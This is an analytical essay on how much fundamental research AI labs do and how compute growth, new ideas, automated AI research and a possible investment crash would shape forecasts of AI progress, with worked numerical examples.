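| Aaronson–Ambainis | Physical Superintelligence | Startup's system running Anthropic's model | Physical Superintelligence |
| Enzyme system | Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, and an agent spotted the repeats | General model, many agents | Anthropic |

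The by-product explanation fits the mathematical results well. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying it found the Erdős counterexample while testing whether advanced models could contribute to research. The model had no special training for mathematics. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it evaluates its models on open research problems during development. By the working rule, testing a model before release is product work, so a project whose aim is development can still produce fundamental knowledge.

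The labs were trying to make models good at mathematics, so "by-product" goes too far if it suggests otherwise. They use mathematics heavily in reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University gave another reason for working on mathematics in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He said companies were recognizing that general intelligence depends on combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

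There is also good evidence for the demonstration explanation. OpenAI wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on the progress of its models. A Millennium problem suits that purpose well because it is widely known to be hard. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* noted that the May result came days before OpenAI was expected to file for a share sale, but OpenAI makes so many announcements that the timing proves little. Anthropic has a similar interest in biology because it sells researchers a product called Claude Science.

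OpenAI seems to have wanted a good test, good publicity and new mathematics from the same project. If it had only wanted publicity, it could have stopped at the famous problems. Instead it tried about 4,000, disclosed how many it had attempted, took advice from an independent group of mathematicians and promised to fund workshops on understanding the proofs.

Anthropic's biology group is harder to explain as a by-product. The company hired biologists, built a laboratory and had one team work on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. Whatever its commercial motive, this is a deliberate investment in fundamental research, and it is better evidence than any of the proofs of what a lab chooses to fund. So far, though, the proofs are a much greater scientific achievement.

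### When scaling pays for research

Because the same model can now serve customers and prove theorems, spending on scaling does not necessarily take money from fundamental research. Much of the argument about the labs assumes that it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab spends $1 billion to train a model for its customers and another $20 million to run it on open mathematics problems. Under the OECD's icebreaker rule, which counts only the extra cost, the lab spent $20 million on mathematics, or about 2 percent of the total. But a lab that wanted only the proofs would have had to spend the whole $1.02 billion. If the lab spends $2 billion on its next model and the same $20 million on open problems, the share for mathematics drops to about 1 percent, even if the better model solves three times as many problems and so triples the lab's output of fundamental mathematics.

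Research and product work still compete for chips and people. The chips that ran 10,000 agents for several days could have served customers, and a lab's best researchers can't work on everything at once. A stronger model also doesn't give a lab a theory of how neural networks learn unless someone uses it to look for one. The enzyme project included a little of that work, since Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's discovery to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

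Spending on scaling also supports research most readily where results are quick to check. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says most recent AI-enabled discoveries have been in areas where verification is relatively fast. OpenAI could check its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours with Lean and another model. Anthropic's agents found the enzyme system in 21.5 hours, but finding out what it does will take experiments, which have to be funded from another part of the budget.

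## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI progress

If AI labs mostly scale known methods, the effect on future progress depends on what drives that progress. If compute drives it, a lab can neglect fundamental research for years while its models keep improving. If progress depends on new ideas, the same neglect could slow it considerably. And if AI systems can do much of the research themselves, scaling may help produce those ideas. Most forecasters believe some mixture of these views, but the implications are easier to see one at a time. The growth rates and arrival rates in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

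### If progress follows compute

The simplest forecast is that models improve in step with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, both within the range of recent estimates, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A 1,000-fold gain then takes about 2.8 years (log 1,000 / log 12).

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
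|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.8 |
| 2× | 3× | 3.9 |
| 2× | 1.5× | 6.3 |

A slowdown in compute alone delays AI progress by about a year. If efficiency gains slow down too, the delay is three and a half years. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on whether finding better methods takes ever more compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that they do. In their model, efficiency $A$ improves at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, $E$:

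$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of efficiency settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute growth halves on a log scale, from fourfold to twofold a year, efficiency growth also halves, from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year. A 1,000-fold gain in compute multiplied by efficiency then takes 5.6 years, twice as long as before.

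They applied this to the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a software task, timed by how long it takes a human, an AI agent can complete with 50 percent reliability. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As a check, they looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ mainly in compute, and found that the horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both. The check covered only two families, and the curve flattened somewhat at the top. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the forecast delay was seven years.

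Those dates already look too late. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. Those doublings would take 14 months at the current pace and 27 months at half of it, so the same slowdown would delay one-month tasks by about a year. The proportional rule may still be right, but a slowdown causes a shorter delay when the milestone is closer.

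*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave a less pessimistic forecast. It predicted that compute limits would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat," and that labs would compensate partly by investing more in better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this compensation in their main model by assuming that compute is the only input to research. When they add human researchers in an appendix, the slowdown is milder if a lab keeps hiring quickly while its compute growth falls.

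If this model is right, the amount of fundamental research at the labs barely affects the forecast, except where that research helps raise efficiency, so a forecaster should mostly watch chips, electricity and money.

### How long compute can keep growing

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how a lab can outgrow the world's supply for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could grow by taking a larger share. If they start at 20 percent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips.

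Companies were already on course to spend almost $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2026, or nearly 1 percent of world output. Once the labs have used up their headroom, fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. As Epoch AI says, that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

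OpenAI's plans already imply some slowing in the growth of its power capacity. It expected its data centers to go from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Local opposition also limits growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

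### If progress waits for new ideas

Suppose instead that AGI needs two breakthroughs, that nobody can start on the second before making the first, and that each arrives at a constant average rate of 0.3 a year once work on it can start. The expected wait is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, for each breakthrough and about 6.7 years for both. The actual wait could be much shorter or longer, and nobody knows the true rate.

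| Breakthroughs per year | Expected wait for two | Chance of both within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13.3 years | 8% | 17% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 years | 23% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 3.3 years | 54% | 80% | 98% |

The historical record doesn't determine the rate of new ideas, because the rate depends on which ideas are counted. Counting all four ideas traced earlier gives about 0.5 a year from 2017 to 2024, while counting only the transformer and reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 0.25. At 0.3 a year, the expected wait for both missing ideas is 6.7 years if researchers must find one before looking for the other, and 5 years if they can look for both at once.

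Fundamental research matters most in this model, but doubling the money spent on it may not double the rate. If doubling the money raised the rate only from 0.3 to 0.36, because the extra researchers mostly tried similar things, the wait would fall from 6.7 years to 5.6. Under these assumptions, the complaint that the labs have become too alike is more worrying than the complaint that fundamental research gets a small share of their budgets.

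Demis Hassabis favors pushing scaling as far as it will go, but also expects AGI to need further breakthroughs. In a January 2025 interview he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the missing abilities, yet still thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum found this inconsistent, since researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades and, in the critics' view, nearly all the new money goes to scaling rather than to the missing science. One critic suggested forecasting each missing ability separately, and expected that most people would then give later dates for AGI.

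The inconsistency is less serious than it looks. Two breakthroughs in sequence would take four years on average if each arrived at a rate of 0.5 a year, which is optimistic but not absurd. Five in sequence would need a rate of 1.25 a year, which is much harder to believe. Forecasting the abilities separately is useful, but it can mislead in the other direction. If each of five abilities has a 70 percent chance of arriving by some date, the chance of all five is 17 percent if they are independent and 70 percent if a single advance would deliver them all. The age of a problem is also a poor guide to how much longer it will last. Reasoning was on Hassabis's list, and within two years models were proving famous theorems.

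The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to van der Weij's summary, 76 percent thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the accompanying panel of 24 researchers saw weaknesses in current systems, including in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events.

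The survey is good evidence that skepticism about scaling was a mainstream opinion. It is weaker evidence about AI itself. Academics have less access to the largest models and some professional interest in other approaches, just as company researchers have a professional interest in scaling. The survey also came before most of the gains from reinforcement learning, and its phrase "current approaches" is vague. A respondent who thought in early 2025 that models needed to reason better might regard later reasoning models as the missing idea or as the same approach scaled up. The question also doesn't cover the possibility that a scaled-up model would find the missing idea.

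### If AI speeds up AI research

One way to estimate what automated research could add is to assume that a lab's compute stays fixed and only its methods improve. If efficiency then triples each year, a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years. The next tenfold gain could take longer, because ideas get harder to find, or less time, because the better model would help more with research.

| Time for each tenfold gain, compared with the one before | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
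|---|---|
| 25% longer | 8.0 |
| The same | 6.3 |
| 20% shorter | 5.1 |
| Half as long | 3.7 |

In the last two rows, progress speeds up without any new chips. Taken literally, the arithmetic gives unlimited progress after about ten years in the third row and four in the fourth. Some limit would stop the acceleration before then, but even a few rounds of it would make a forecast based on compute inaccurate.

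Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors worked out a condition for this kind of self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort, $e$ is how much a better model adds to research effort, and $c$ is how much better methods improve the model. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points, which makes $c$ about 6.5. They set $r$ to 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. So $e$ has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to reach that threshold.

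The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

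That conclusion is sensitive to the value of $r$, which depends on the estimate that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, as Anson Ho guessed for all of training, and research inputs still tripled, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit of each extra point to keep rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

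Even a real acceleration could be temporary, because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. If two processes each account for half the cost of a training run and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45 percent. Even making that process free would only halve the original cost, so progress stalls until AI can improve the other one. AI could also become much better at narrow, easily checked work, such as optimizing code, without improving as much at everything else.

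### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab betting on automated research. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop," meaning AI that builds its successor, the core of its business plan. He says the company also warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

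*When AI builds itself* presents some impressive evidence. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The company also regularly asks new models to make a small training program run faster. Their average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another test, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision, using about $18,000 of compute, while two researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

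Choosing what to study is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The comparison favors the model because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had made mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that lines of code overstate productivity. Still, it published these results less than five months before filing to sell shares, so it had reason to make its progress look fast.

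Its main answer to the worry about missing ideas is that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and most progress between them is incremental, with labs scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is true of the number of improvements but much less true of how much they contributed, since Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 percent of the progress in methods up to 2023 to two changes. A system that automated all the small improvements and none of the large ones would have missed most of that gain. But it might also have freed people to look for the large ones, so this doesn't show that automation would fail.

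The company says progress could stall without a new idea or enough chips and power, but considers this unlikely. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, it thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does more and more of the work while people keep setting the direction. Others were less confident of a large speedup. In August 2025, METR found that the median AI expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

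### Whether chips or people limit research

Automated researchers help much less if a lab is short of chips for experiments. How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for fewer experiments, while below 1 each input is of limited use without the other. Suppose a lab that depends equally on both gets ten times as many researchers and no more chips. Its research effort rises about 4.6-fold if $\sigma$ is 2.58, 1.8-fold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is zero.

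In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year. As researchers became more expensive relative to compute, the labs used far more compute per researcher, which gave an estimate of 2.58. On this evidence, a shortage of chips need not prevent rapid automated progress.

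Experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, so a near-full-scale experiment became much more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

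Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second analysis also controls for training compute, so nearly the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate depends heavily on changes in headcount, which included sales and office staff. The first estimate is also less certain than they suggest, because another way of pricing compute lowers it from above the critical value of 1 to 0.89.

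Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model. A lab could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra chips and others extra staff. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

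How much additional researchers would speed up progress probably depends on the type of research. Theory and small-scale interpretability need few chips, so more researchers, human or artificial, should help. Testing whether a new architecture still works at the largest scale requires many chips, however good the researchers are.

### Why forecasts were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

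The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

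Other forecasts held up. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. His revenue forecast may even turn out too high. He scored his own predictions, and several of the tests measure related abilities, so the article is less systematic than a forecasting tournament. But the errors are large and mostly in one direction, so anyone who was confident in 2025 that progress was about to stall should take them seriously.

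They don't show *why* progress was fast. A supporter of the compute model can point out that labs kept scaling, and that Todd's central claim was that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep working. Someone who thinks ideas matter most can reply that reasoning models were a new idea, and that their view predicts rapid gains after a breakthrough. Believers in automated research can cite METR's tentative finding that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

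Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting mistakes, neither of which concerns the causes of AI progress. He wasn't sure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, but he had treated it as more like going from 10 to 12. Correcting that error improves a forecast whatever is driving progress.

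The record counts most against the claim that the labs needed another breakthrough before they could make rapid progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will need one later. In the ideas model, a lab can improve quickly for years by exploiting one breakthrough and then slow down when the gains run out, so 18 months of rapid progress could occur whether or not the labs will eventually need another.

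### What a fall in investment would do

No lab seems to have said publicly what it would cut first if investment fell, so forecasters have to infer it from incentives and the history of other companies.

If money became tight, labs would probably keep serving customers wherever revenue covers the running costs, and keep making cheap improvements to existing models, because these help sales quickly. They could easily postpone the largest training runs. Large exploratory experiments would be the most likely to be cut, since they cost a great deal and may produce nothing. The fate of small teams working on theory or interpretability is harder to predict. Cutting them saves little at a lab that spends billions on compute, but companies short of money have often cut science anyway, as Alcatel-Lucent did at Bell Labs.

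The labs also differ greatly in how exposed they are. Google can pay for DeepMind out of its advertising profits. OpenAI lost more than $20 billion on its operations in 2025 and depends much more on investors. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and was taking in more cash than it spent. But half of its roughly $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases falls due before 2031, or more than $100 billion a year, so without new revenue its cash would cover little more than one year of payments.

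Compute would remain after a crash because the chips already exist. Suppose the stock of compute has just tripled from 1 unit to 3, so companies bought 2 units in the past year. Suppose also that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI, and that no chips wear out.

| Spending on new chips | Growth in the stock, first year | Second year | Third year |
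|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 87% | 60% | 49% |
| Halves, then stays flat | 43% | 39% | 37% |

Even if spending halved, compute would still grow by about 40 percent a year. In the compute model, a 1,000-fold gain takes 3.1 years at the pace before the crash. It would then take 4.8 years if efficiency kept tripling each year, and 9.3 years if efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year. Progress would be much slower, but the slowdown wouldn't be visible for some months because of the models already in training.

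In the ideas model, the effect of a crash depends on which researchers lose their jobs. If the cuts fell on data centers and left exploratory work alone, the expected wait for two breakthroughs would stay at 6.7 years. If they halved the rate of discovery, it would rise to 13.3 years. A crash might help some fundamental research, because idle chips would be cheap to rent. At $2 an hour, a university with $10 million can rent 5 million chip-hours, and at 50 cents it can rent 20 million. François Chollet, who thought the field explored more directions when it was smaller, might expect an improvement. That seems optimistic, since start-ups with no product would struggle to raise money just when they could hire the best people.

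A crash would slow automated research, which needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. It would also weaken the loop in which better models earn more revenue, which labs spend on more compute. The damage would be greatest if the crash came before AI could speed up research without additional chips. After that, a lab's progress might still accelerate with a fixed number of chips.

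Bouchard originally asked on the forum whether a crash should change anyone's mind about AGI. It should if investors left because customers had found that the models didn't do useful work. It should matter much less if the crash happened because interest rates rose, or because labs had promised to buy more chips than a growing business could pay for.
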